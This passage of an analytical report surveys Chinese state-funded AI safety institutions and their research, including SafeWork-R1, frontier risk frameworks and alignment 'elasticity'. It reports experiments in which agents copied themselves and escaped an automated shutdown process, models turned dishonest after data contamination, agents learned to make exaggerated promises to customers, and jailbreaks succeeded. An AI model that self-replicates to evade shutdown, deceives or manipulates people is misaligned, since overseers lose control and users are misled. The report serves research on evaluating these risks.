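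A key laboratory in China is usually a status that a ministry or local government gives to researchers already employed at existing institutions. The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment seems to fit this pattern. The Institute of Automation leads it, and Peking University and Beijing Normal University take part, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. The laboratory belongs to a city "matrix" for AI safety governance. Its status may bring money and equipment.

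Zhu Songchun, who had taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) with government support in 2020. Zhu wants to build general AI from small amounts of data and argues that such a system needs values of its own. Work on human values is therefore part of the institute's main research, where a funding analyst could easily miss it. But a system with its own values is not necessarily aligned with anyone else's, so it would be wrong to count the whole institute as a safety laboratory. BIGAI was also not a founding member of China's national safety network.

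### The industry ministry's testers

CAICT, which Yu Xiaohui leads under the industry ministry, was founded long before the current interest in AI safety. It has tested AI systems for outside developers since 2018. It also runs a ministry laboratory for AI evaluation and the AI Industry Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions.

CAICT tests models and helps write industry rules more than it develops alignment methods. Its first safety benchmark, from 2024, mixed several meanings of *anquan*. It tested models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", as well as for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". Elmgren and Guest thought the last two might reflect concern about losing control of AI. A CAICT report on its testing platform had cited warnings by the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton about AI taking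 over from humanity.

In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of the benchmark. It added sections on agents, on industries such as energy and finance, and on frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. In 2025 CAICT had published results only on hallucinations, where a model makes things up, and on the security of coding models. Concordia AI noted that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new topics, and it was unclear when the rest would follow.

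Companies register to take part in CAICT's safety evaluations, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains. Elmgren and Guest suspected that many do so because a good score helps them sell a model. The evaluations give CAICT regular access to industry, but developers have little reason to volunteer their newest model for a test it might fail.

### Peng Cheng, Zhongguancun and other laboratories

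China reserves the title "national laboratory" for a small group of institutions that do strategically important research. Two of them are relevant to AI, but neither appears to have an alignment unit.

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen supplies computing power for research in many fields and has helped train advanced Chinese models. Its director, Gao Wen, has spoken publicly about severe AI accidents and co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. Elmgren and Guest found that the laboratory's researchers had done some safety work, citing a paper on watermarks, hidden marks that let a developer prove someone copied a model. Such marks protect the developer's property and have little to do with the model's goals. Elmgren and Guest also advised foreign institutes against working with Peng Cheng because of its close links to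 the Chinese military.

The evidence that Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing works on AI safety is a commentary by its experts on TC260's first AI safety framework, published in a journal overseen by a state cybersecurity body. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the experts called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns", quoted Hinton, and warned that AI could make cyber and biological threats worse. They clearly knew the literature on extreme risks, but the commentary doesn't show that the laboratory runs experiments on those risks.

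Provinces and districts have also founded laboratories. The Zhejiang provincial government set up Zhejiang Lab in 2017 to research computing. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, has directed it since 2023 and now sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI. Wang has argued that AI governance needs both technical and institutional answers, but this is a personal view, not a research programme.

In June 2026 Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, opened an AI and Robotics Safety Testing Center for local companies, along with a centre that responds to security incidents. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang opens 2 hubs to secure AI, robotics Industry* (2026) presents both as support for the district's AI and robotics industries. Most of the work is probably product testing of kinds (b) and (c), such as checking whether a robot is reliable and hard to hack.

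### The safety hub at Tsinghua

In July 2026 Tsinghua University's College of AI launched a safety research hub, named on the university's news page as 清智人工智能安全枢纽. The college opened in April 2024 under Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. It describes its mission as cutting-edge AI research and training, without singling out safety.

The fullest English account of the launch is *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast by Nathan Labenz, an American who attended. The hub has five founding leaders, including a European professor who is taking a post at Tsinghua. They plan to invite foreign researchers for residencies in Beijing and to pay for their own students to visit similar centres abroad. Several speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models. Both give researchers from different organisations a place to work together,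 so the hub will probably operate more like a shared workplace than a conventional laboratory.

According to Labenz, the organisers said that the money came from neither the government nor the university. He assumed it was philanthropic but did not fully understand the arrangement. If the organisers were right, the hub is not a state-funded laboratory, although a public university hosts it and is hiring one of its leaders. Its launch is good evidence that Beijing's universities want more alignment research, but only weak evidence that the state is paying for it.

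### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley Park, England. Chinese officials and scientists attended, and some of the scientists began to want a Chinese institute. This led to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its members presented in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

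Singer and colleagues wrote the main study of the association for Carnegie, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. The interviews matter because much of the bargaining took place in private. Two of its three authors had also written *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, so the two studies are not independent of each other.

The first public sign of support for a national AI safety institute appears to have come at a BAAI conference in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. Over the next few months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions and websites that seemed to be bids for the role. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The government then avoided choosing between the bidders, and most of the serious candidates joined a single network,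 an approach that Canada, France and India had also taken.

The eight founding members are:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor;
- BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another research institute of the industry ministry.

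CCID's membership in the network surprised Singer and colleagues, since the organisation had little to do with AI safety. It provides services to more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and has a branch that works with the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggested that CCID might handle the network's administration, or represent economic development interests alongside members more concerned with safety.

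Tsinghua is at the centre of the network. The association's address and telephone number are at the university. Three of the four people the study profiles are also there: Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Fu is not on the association's website, but she announced the association at another event in Paris and wrote about it in the *South China Morning Post*. All three are well connected in government and abroad, and the association gives them a more official platform.

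Singer and colleagues concluded that the association's main job was to represent China in talks with other countries' institutes. They found few signs of a domestic role, and the association did not seem set up to test frontier models as the British and American institutes do. Some of its members run such tests, but they did so before joining. As of June 2025, the association did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English.

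At the Paris launch, its members released a document asking governments to spend more on AI safety research, without naming a sum, and to cooperate against misuse by terrorists and criminals. In the English version, they also called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese version, they called for early warning about such systems but didn't mention thresholds, which would be harder to agree on. "Safety" also comes before "development" in the English name but after it in the Chinese one.

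Singer and colleagues thought the government supported the association mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, while the people who built the association seemed more worried about the risks of AI. The association could still be useful within China if its members used their new standing to win stricter tests or more money. Singer and colleagues named the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early sign of whether members would do so.

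The association gained standing at the conference, where it organised the first plenary session on safety, with a vice-mayor of Shanghai among the speakers. Huo Fupeng of the NDRC said that the association's members had founded it "with the support of the government". Concordia AI noted that this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed government support. Huo's statement fits a guess in the Carnegie study that the NDRC might be the association's backer, but he did not say which part of the government had helped or whether it had paid for anything.

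At the same session, CAICT and other members released a new version of the safety commitments that Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. Wang (2025) reported for the technology site IThome that CAICT planned to follow up through disclosure and testing. CAICT was already doing this kind of work. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* pointed out that DeepSeek, whose model had surprised foreign rivals that January, was missing from the new round.

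A year later, on 18 July 2026, the association held a closed meeting in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua bodies. Yao presented the university's work on automated testing, and colleagues discussed benchmarks and national AI capabilities. The Institute for AI International Governance's report, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), lists research on safety evaluation among the association's tasks, along with standards and diplomacy, which is a broader description than the Carnegie study gave. But the research at the meeting came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the report mentions no power to make developers submit models for testing.

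### Zhou Bowen's role at TC260

The Shanghai AI Laboratory can influence rule-making more directly through TC260, the standards committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework. On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a working group for AI safety, WG9, with Zhou Bowen as chair. Previously, AI safety was mainly the responsibility of a group on emerging technologies that also covered quantum computing.

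A standard can affect far more models than a laboratory can test. If a TC260 standard requires developers to check for deception before releasing an agent, and a regulator adopts it, companies have to run that test. Zhou's laboratory has experience with such tests and could supply the methods. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results.

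The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The last three are cybersecurity or police bodies, so their representatives are probably more familiar with hacking and illegal content than with training methods that produce deceptive models.

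TC260's priorities for 2026, published on 4 April, reflect that balance. None is specifically about alignment, but two of them, safety for agents and "guardrails" that limit what AI systems do, could cover loss of control. The others are rating the security of AI applications, assessing developers' security capabilities, regulating chatbots that imitate people, and protecting data.

The committee has also dropped frontier risks before. An early draft of its technical standard for generative AI mentioned deception by AI and the production of biological weapons as long-term risks. TC260 later began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, and Elmgren and Guest found that the first draft of that standard omitted both risks. But in January 2025 TC260 proposed a list of 24 current and future standards that included plans for work on loss of control and "safety alignment".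 Concordia AI expected an updated list to be among WG9's first tasks. The updated list would be a better test of Zhou's influence than the speech in March, because it would show which frontier risks the committee intends to cover in its standards.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory may also have a conflict of interest. It builds models and is not independent of the industry it supports, and its director is now in charge of standards for other developers. This arrangement brings technical knowledge to the committee, but a laboratory with a mission to help Chinese AI companies may hesitate to propose tests that would delay them.

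### New resources and new names

An announcement adds to safety research only if someone gets a new post, new equipment or additional money. The table applies this test to the main changes since 2018.

| Date | Change | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BAAI opens; CAICT starts testing AI systems for others | A general AI laboratory and a testing service |
| 2020 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and BIGAI open | Two general AI laboratories |
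| Second half of 2024 | Beijing-AISI emerges | An institute for safety, under a professor from the Institute of Automation |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA launches | A shared name for eight existing institutions |
| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory announces SafeWork | A safety programme inside an existing laboratory |
| March 2026 | TC260 sets up WG9 | A formal role for people from existing institutions |
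| June 2026 | Longgang opens its testing centre | A local testing service for industry |
| July 2026 | Tsinghua launches its safety hub | Residencies and at least one post, reportedly without government money |

Of the changes since 2024, Beijing-AISI and the Longgang centre are the most likely to have brought new public money, and only Beijing-AISI has a clear interest in frontier risks. SafeWork may well have cost more than either, since training models is expensive, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory could have moved staff and computers from other projects instead of getting new money.

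Some people have roles at several institutions, so a count of institutions would also count them several times. Yao leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's College of AI and Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. He also helped build CnAISDA. Zeng works at the Institute of Automation, directs Beijing-AISI and announced a separate "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. The number of safety bodies in Beijing and Shanghai can therefore grow by several a year while many of the same scientists do the work.

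## What experiments at state-funded laboratories have done and found

In its SafeWork programme, the Shanghai AI Laboratory retrained an Alibaba model to be safer, and the model also improved on most tests of general ability. Researchers in the programme also tested Chinese and American models for severe risks. They found warning signs in several areas, though no model crossed a red line in 2025. A state-funded group at Peking University found that later training can easily undo alignment. Zeng Yi's group in Beijing has proposed a broader approach and begun to build its own tests.

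### The AI-45° Law

Zhou Bowen and three colleagues set out the 45-degree law in December 2024. It holds that safety and capability should rise together along a diagonal. Their paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), calls the present state of the field "crippled AI" because capability has grown much faster than safety and developers tend to add protections only after someone finds a flaw.

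The red lines lie at the lower right of the law's graph, where capability is high and safety is low. Yang and colleagues took five of them from the International Dialogues on AI Safety: self-replication or self-improvement, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, cyberattacks and deception. A model needs only basic testing until it crosses the yellow lines, which come before the red ones, and stricter checks after that.

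Despite its name, the law is a goal, and Yang and colleagues allow some deviation from the diagonal. *R²AI* (2025), a later paper that restates the law, says that a lasting fall below the line increases the risk of catastrophe, while staying above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation". So developers can also miss this goal by being too cautious, for instance by holding back a capable model until they have solved every known safety problem. This fits the official formula that gives development and *anquan* equal weight.

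An angle of 45 degrees only means something if both axes use comparable units, and nobody has a common unit for capability and safety. A developer could make almost any improvement look like 45 degrees by rescaling one axis. The law is therefore useful as advice to improve both, but a developer can't use it to work out how much safety a given gain in capability requires.

Yang and colleagues also sort safety methods into three layers, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between noticing a pattern, intervening in it and imagining how things could have gone differently. In the first layer, developers train a model on examples of good answers or make it unlearn harmful material. In the second, people can inspect and correct the model's reasoning. In the third, the model examines its own decisions and considers what would have happened if it had chosen otherwise. Yang and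 colleagues placed most models of the time on the lowest of five levels of trustworthiness and OpenAI's o1-preview on the second-lowest. These ratings were judgements in a position paper, not experimental results.

### How the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1

Seven months later the laboratory put the law into practice. Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model built from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles text and images. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

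Most of the retraining used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The result depends heavily on the scoring programs, and the laboratory built three of these "verifiers":

- The safety verifier judges whether a reply is harmful. Annotators labelled replies from Google's Gemini 2.0 and another model to train it. Their labels included "unnecessary refusal", so a model could not earn a perfect score by refusing everything.
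- The value verifier judges whether a reply fits human values. Its 80,000 training examples cover more than 70 kinds of situation, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the scenarios.
- The knowledge verifier scores answers in science and mathematics. It treats a correct answer that the model was unsure of as a bad example, to discourage lucky guesses.

The training had four stages.

In the first stage, the model learned step-by-step reasoning by imitating worked examples, many of them written by more capable models. The laboratory discarded examples with wrong answers or repetitive reasoning. The model received no reward at this stage.

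**Stage 2: several goals at once.** The model first practised general tasks alone, then general tasks together with safety and values. The laboratory chose this order because models tended to forget their safety training when they went on to harder subjects. The reward was a weighted sum of four scores:

R = w₁·R(visual focus) + w₂·R(helpful) + w₃·R(format) + w₄·R(task)

The first score rewards attention to the important parts of an image. The second rewards useful answers to harmless questions and careful answers to risky ones, and the third rewards reasoning before answering. The fourth depends on the task. For example, it rewards a safe reply to a dangerous request and a correct reply to a mathematics question. The laboratory gave the four scores weights of similar scale so that none would dominate.

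The third stage trained the model to reason more briefly, because the laboratory had noticed that reasoning models often wrote unsafe material in their working even when the final answer was safe. The training sorted the answers to each general question by length, then slightly raised the reward for the shorter half and slightly lowered it for the longer half. Answers to safety and value questions kept their ordinary rewards from the verifiers.

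In the fourth stage, the model learned to search the web, read pages and state how sure it was of its answer. It was rewarded for accuracy and for reliability, which meant being confident when right and unsure when wrong. The training gave reliability more weight when it fell below a target of 0.9 and less when it rose above the target. This stage is the most closely related to honesty, since a model that sounds certain about a guess misleads its user.

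### Scores against the original model

The laboratory compared SafeWork-R1 with the Qwen model it started from. All figures are percentages, and higher is better in every row except the last.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, average of four benchmarks | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| Values, average of two benchmarks | 49.9 | 64.9 |
| General ability, average of five benchmarks | 61.2 | 68.9 |
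| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Answers that were wrong but confident, in search tests | 43 | 8 |

SafeWork-R1's biggest safety gain, from 38.2% to 90.5%, came on a benchmark where the text and the image each look harmless but a careless answer could be dangerous. The model also accepted 99.2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 91.2%. The laboratory thus avoided the easiest way to make a model look safe, which is to have it refuse more often.

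The gains in general ability were uneven. Half of the total gain came from one benchmark of olympiad problems, where the score rose from 40.4% to 59.9%. SafeWork-R1 lost 11.4 points on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Most people consider following instructions part of alignment. Shanghai AI Lab describes the loss as "no significant drop", which is hard to accept when it presents a 7.7-point rise in general ability as substantial.

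The results show that one training programme can raise safety and most measures of capability together. They can't show that the safety training contributed to the capability gains, because the laboratory trained the model for both. Comparing the model with a second copy of Qwen trained on the general tasks alone would be a stronger test of the 45-degree law.

Most of the safety tests concern harmful content, and few concern deception or loss of control. In the laboratory's own example, SafeWork-R1 received a question about improving one's balance on a snowboard, with a photograph of a trick in a city street. It gave tips, then warned the user to wear protective gear and check that the place was safe and legal. This answer is sensible but gives little evidence of whether the model would resist being shut down. Of the three kinds of work on *anquan*, the training methods belong to (a), alignment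 and frontier safety, but many of the tests could equally serve (c), content control.

The laboratory also looked for signs of what it calls "safety aha moments" in its models. Researchers measured how much a model's internal state at each word had in common with a safe reference answer. The measure jumped at certain words, such as "remember" and "avoid", which suggests that the model represents something about safety at those points. The jumps are weak evidence that the model understands why an answer is dangerous, because a model trained to add warnings would probably show them even without that understanding.

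In a separate study, 243 volunteers talked to SafeWork-R1 and four other models, with at least five exchanges each. The laboratory reported that only SafeWork-R1 never used deceptive strategies. It based this conclusion on the wording of the conversations, which can't by itself reveal whether a model is hiding something.

### Self-grading and borrowed models

The laboratory assessed its own model, which is a serious problem for some of these tests. Researchers attacked SafeWork-R1 with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. In conversations of several turns, it gave harmless replies 90.2% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the original Qwen model and 81.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The laboratory's safety verifier judged these replies, but it had also supplied rewards during SafeWork-R1's training, so the model would naturally score well.

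Shanghai AI Lab's researchers read some of the conversations themselves and reported that some answers with low harm scores contained harmful material. They also noticed that SafeWork-R1 added more warnings than other models. The verifier may have scored answers as safe because they included warnings, in which case its errors would favour SafeWork-R1 over the other models.

The laboratory can better defend its other results. GPT-4o judged the test of harmless requests, and many of the general exams have fixed answers. FLAMES, the value benchmark with the largest gain, uses its own scoring program. But Yan Teng, a core lead on SafeWork-R1, also co-wrote FLAMES, so that test was not wholly independent. An outside group would need to repeat the jailbreak tests with a different judge before anyone could rely on the comparison with Claude.

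Scores also depend on which questions the laboratory asks. The model scored 77.1 on 1,000 internal safety prompts, well below the 89.2% average on the public benchmarks, and ordinary users will ask questions that are in neither set. The laboratory raised the internal score to 93.8 by steering answers as the model wrote them, using separate models to score several possible continuations and pick the best.

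Much of this work relies on models that companies trained. Alibaba supplied the base model, Qwen, and models from Google and OpenAI helped produce the training data. This doesn't weaken the experiment, because alignment researchers usually start from an existing model, and a public one makes the comparison easier to check. The laboratory also applied its method to other models. In a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained further, the share of confident wrong answers in the search tests fell from 64% to 8%, so the benefit isn't limited to Qwen.

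An estimate of state support should exclude the first and usually most expensive part of the training, which Alibaba paid for. The state laboratory paid for the safety work that followed, which still needed far more computing power than a small grant could buy. The laboratory tested its training software with a smaller model on 512 processors and reported that the software ran almost as efficiently on more than 1,000.

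### How the framework sorts models into zones

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers risk tests of 18 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory made none of these models, so it was not grading its own work. The tests apply a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. Its seven risk areas include cyberattacks and collusion between AI systems.

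In the framework, a red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line marks a realistic threat that could contribute to such an outcome. The framework defines a threat by the combination of where a model is used, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. For example, skill at finding software flaws is more worrying in a model that anyone can use anonymously than in one that only a hospital's security team can use.

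The lines divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer should add safeguards and control who uses the model.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk.

In biology, for example, the laboratory first gave the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The model got 86.3% right, compared with 60.5% for human experts. It also scored 88.4% on predicting whether proteins are toxic. Higher scores on these two tests mean higher risk.

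Next, the laboratory tested whether the model would refuse to help. It refused 84.5% of openly harmful questions, but only 50.4% of a second set with more sophisticated prompts. The laboratory combined the four results into a safety score by averaging the two refusal rates with the share of questions the model got *wrong* on the two knowledge tests:

(0.137 + 0.116 + 0.845 + 0.504) / 4 ≈ 0.40

Rating a model's zone also requires judging the real threat, because building a weapon takes materials and practical skill as well as the knowledge an exam tests. The laboratory concluded that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models in biology and chemistry, and that a firmer answer would need a detailed study of how an attacker might use the models.

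The safety score falls as a model learns more biology, even if it refuses just as many dangerous requests. By the same formula, Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller and less capable model, scores about 0.64, partly because it refuses more and partly because it knows less. A model with perfect knowledge that refused every dangerous request would score only 0.5. A developer whose model learns more biology would therefore struggle to follow the 45-degree line, however good the model's refusals were.

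Across all seven areas, the laboratory found no model in the red zone:

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks; AI research without human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Strategic deception; self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
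| Collusion | No zone, since the risk doesn't depend on one model's abilities alone |

Newer models tended to score lower on safety than older ones for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. This is the opposite of what the 45-degree law recommends and supports Zhou's complaint that safety is falling behind.

The laboratory stopped adding models on 10 July 2025, and the green ratings were soon out of date. By August 2026, Concordia AI, which monitors company models separately, had recorded a severalfold rise in its risk indices, and multiple models had passed a key threshold.

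### What changed in 2026

The laboratory published a new version of its tests in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and eight from Chinese companies. It updates five of the seven areas, but not collusion or the combined area of biology and chemistry. The paper's overview no longer gives zone ratings, so it doesn't show how many models had moved from green to yellow.

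They also started to test remedies. In the cyber tests, which they expanded from 15 to 32 simulated environments, one AI system attacked while another repaired the weaknesses the attacks exposed. This led to more successful repairs. In the persuasion tests, they measured how far one model could shift another's opinions, then trained models to be harder to sway. The training reduced the shifts by up to 62% without harming general ability. It protects AI systems from manipulation but doesn't stop a persuasive model from manipulating people.

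In state-funded experiments on deception, Liu and colleagues studied "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on flawed examples in one subject becomes dishonest in others. Contaminating 1–5% of the training data was enough to cause this. Reducing the share of flawed examples made models only slightly more honest.

A good benchmark score before release may not carry over to daily use. Liu and colleagues tested this with agents that keep memories of past tasks and write their own tools. Many of the agents picked up bad habits as they gained experience. A sales agent, for instance, might learn from its records that exaggerated promises earn high ratings, and keep making them at the customer's expense. Some agents also reused unsafe tools they had built earlier. Reminding the agents to be safe helped in some cases, but much of the problem remained, and the researchers found no defence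 that worked reliably.

This supports the objection, since a test of a new agent would miss habits it develops later. But it also shows that a laboratory can study such changes in advance by testing agents over time.

In one experiment, researchers let OpenClaw agents read Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite the file that describes their own character. They then tried to trick several models with hidden instructions and fake websites, before and after giving them a file that one agent had rewritten. The attacks worked less often with the rewritten file, which was a better result than expected. The success rate fell from 53% to 33% for one Qwen model and from 37% to 33% for a larger one.

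Liu and colleagues suspected that people had influenced the results by posting heavily about safety, the subject of 34 of the site's 100 most popular posts. On a site full of bad advice, the agents might have changed for the worse. The test was also small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 attacks, so the fall from 37% to 33% is probably due to a single attack that failed the second time.

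**Self-replication under threat.** In the new self-replication test, an agent ran an online service and had instructions to keep it available, while an automated process kept shutting down copies of the agent. The agent could add copies in the same place, where they would soon be shut down too, or escape by setting up a separate service out of the process's reach. DeepSeek-V3 made copies in 90% of runs and escaped in 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did both in 70% of runs when it answered without extended reasoning. In 14 of the 21 model configurations, the agent never escaped.

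The experiment shows that some models will copy themselves to complete a task, which is worrying for anyone who wants to shut one down. The researchers describe the escapes as self-preservation, but the agents had been told that their job was to keep the service running, so the experiment doesn't show that they value their own survival. The researchers used the older models from the 2025 report, so the results don't cover GPT-5.2 or the other newer systems.

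The laboratory and Concordia AI revised the underlying framework in July 2026. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe version 2.0 as a cycle of six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process. This version has specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

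Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, wrote a companion framework for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Many of the safeguards in version 2.0 assume that a developer can watch how people use a model, restrict access or withdraw it. None of this is possible once the weights are public, so the companion framework sets its warning thresholds at a lower level of capability. It leaves out loss of control because the team found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. They warn that users who fine-tune a model on harmless data may accidentally weaken its safety training.

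### Why alignment can wear off

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), a paper by Peking University researchers, offers an explanation for this weakness that treats a language model as a way of compressing text. The better a model predicts the next word, the less information it needs to store a passage. Training a model on one kind of text makes it better at compressing that kind.

A developer trains a model in two main steps. Pre-training uses an enormous amount of text, and alignment training uses a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. Suppose that someone then trains the model on a little more data of a different kind. The model becomes worse at compressing both of the earlier sets, but by very different amounts. The central result is that the change is inversely related to the size of each set:

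change for alignment data / change for pre-training data ≈ size of pre-training data / size of alignment data

If the pre-training set is 10,000 times larger, the harmful effect on the alignment data is roughly 10,000 times as large. The researchers call this "elasticity" because the model tends to return to its earlier state, like a stretched spring. "Resist" in the title is also a metaphor and doesn't mean the model is trying to keep its old values.

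The researchers tested the theory by fine-tuning models to behave in one way and then training them on examples of the opposite behaviour. The first behaviour faded quickly, then more slowly as the models approached the behaviour they had learned in pre-training. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data, which is a problem for developers who expect alignment to become easier as models grow.

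The theory relies on a simplifying assumption about how the data is distributed, and the researchers lacked the resources to test elasticity through the whole of pre-training and alignment. They also did not determine how much data the effect requires to appear or whether it holds for models that handle images as well as text.

SafeWork-R1 received its safety training after Alibaba's pre-training. If elasticity applies to it, a company that fine-tuned it for customer service could lose much of the gain from 63.4% to 89.2% on safety benchmarks without noticing. Repeating the benchmarks after a round of ordinary fine-tuning would be an easy way to test this.

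The same relation also suggests a remedy, including far more material on good behaviour in pre-training. A university group that downloads finished models can't do this on its own, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory is better placed to try it because it builds models.

### Co-alignment in Beijing

Zeng Yi's group argues in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) that people and very capable AI systems should adapt to each other, whereas most alignment researchers try to fit AI to human values as they are. The group proposes supervising AI systems from outside, with people making the final decisions, and also trying to give the systems self-awareness and empathy so that they would want to treat people well.

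The supervision half of the proposal resembles other alignment research. The empathy half is much harder to test, because researchers disagree about what would count as empathy in a machine, and a deceptive system could imitate it. Nobody can yet try the full proposal on the kind of AI it is meant for, one that far surpasses its supervisors, so the paper is best read as a research programme.

The group has since moved towards measurement. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for evaluating frontier risks. Of its 21 authors, 20 list the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance as an affiliation, so the city's new institute is producing research on severe risks. But 18 of the 21 also belong to a laboratory at the Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor. Much of the new institute's work therefore comes from an existing team.

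A benchmark can reveal that a model is dangerous, but showing that co-alignment would make it safer would require the group to train one model with its methods and another with standard ones, then give both the same tests. The Shanghai laboratory's comparison of SafeWork-R1 with Qwen has faults, but it is closer to this kind of experiment.

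## What counts of published papers show about who does safety research

Universities write most of the Chinese research on frontier AI safety and had 20 of the 28 most active research groups. The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write about one paper in ten. Companies appear less often, though they may do safety work they never publish. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, nearly four times the monthly average in early 2024.

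### How Concordia AI counts

According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, the main count covers published papers and preprints, which researchers put online before peer review. Concordia AI includes a paper only if it studies a large general model or an AI model for scientific research. The count would include a test of whether a chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent, but not a study of why a small vision program misread a stop sign, even if the study's lessons also applied to larger systems. Concordia AI accepts that this rule excludes many relevant papers, because it wants a dataset with few doubtful cases.

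Concordia AI counts a paper as Chinese if Chinese authors made a "substantial contribution" to it. This criterion leaves room for judgement, and Concordia AI has applied it generously. Its 2024 list of leading groups included Microsoft's research laboratory in China and a team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, even though that team's safety researchers were in the United States.

Concordia AI identifies the leading groups by the last two or three names on each paper. In computer science these are usually the senior scientists who guided the work, while the student who ran most of the experiments is listed first. Concordia AI calls a group a "key research group" if at least one of its scientists appears in those last places on three or more papers, so the label doesn't distinguish a group with three papers from one with thirty.

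Concordia AI also sorts the papers by subject. The last column of the table matches these categories to the three kinds of work on *anquan*: (a) alignment and frontier safety, (b) explainable and robust AI, and (c) content control and cybersecurity.

| Category | Example from the 2024 report | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: controlling a model's tendencies | Peking University on how a weaker model can correct a stronger one | (a) |
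| Robustness: withstanding attacks and disturbances | Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI on hidden triggers in shopping agents | (b) |
| Systemic safety: wider risks such as cyberattacks, misuse of science and deepfakes | Fudan University on watermarks for AI-written text | (a), (c) |
| Evaluation: detecting dangerous abilities | Tianjin University on tests for power-seeking | (a) |
| Interpretability: explaining a model's inner workings | Peking University on reading beliefs from a model's internal activity | (a), (b) |

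So even this narrow count includes some research that has little to do with a model's goals. Alignment was the most common subject in the 2024 report. Interpretability was rare, partly because of the counting rule, since much interpretability research uses small models.

In its review of 2024, Concordia AI found that alignment and robustness still dominated, but that interpretability papers had grown in number and as a share of the total. Seventeen papers that year had the word "agent" in their titles. Two others looked for ways to stop people from fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes, a problem similar to the one the Peking University researchers explained with their theory of elasticity.

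### Growth since 2023

Concordia AI released the latest edition of its report on 14 July 2026. The table combines its main results, as EconoTimes reported them, with the earlier figures.

| Period | Papers a month | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to autumn 2023 | 6 | Average |
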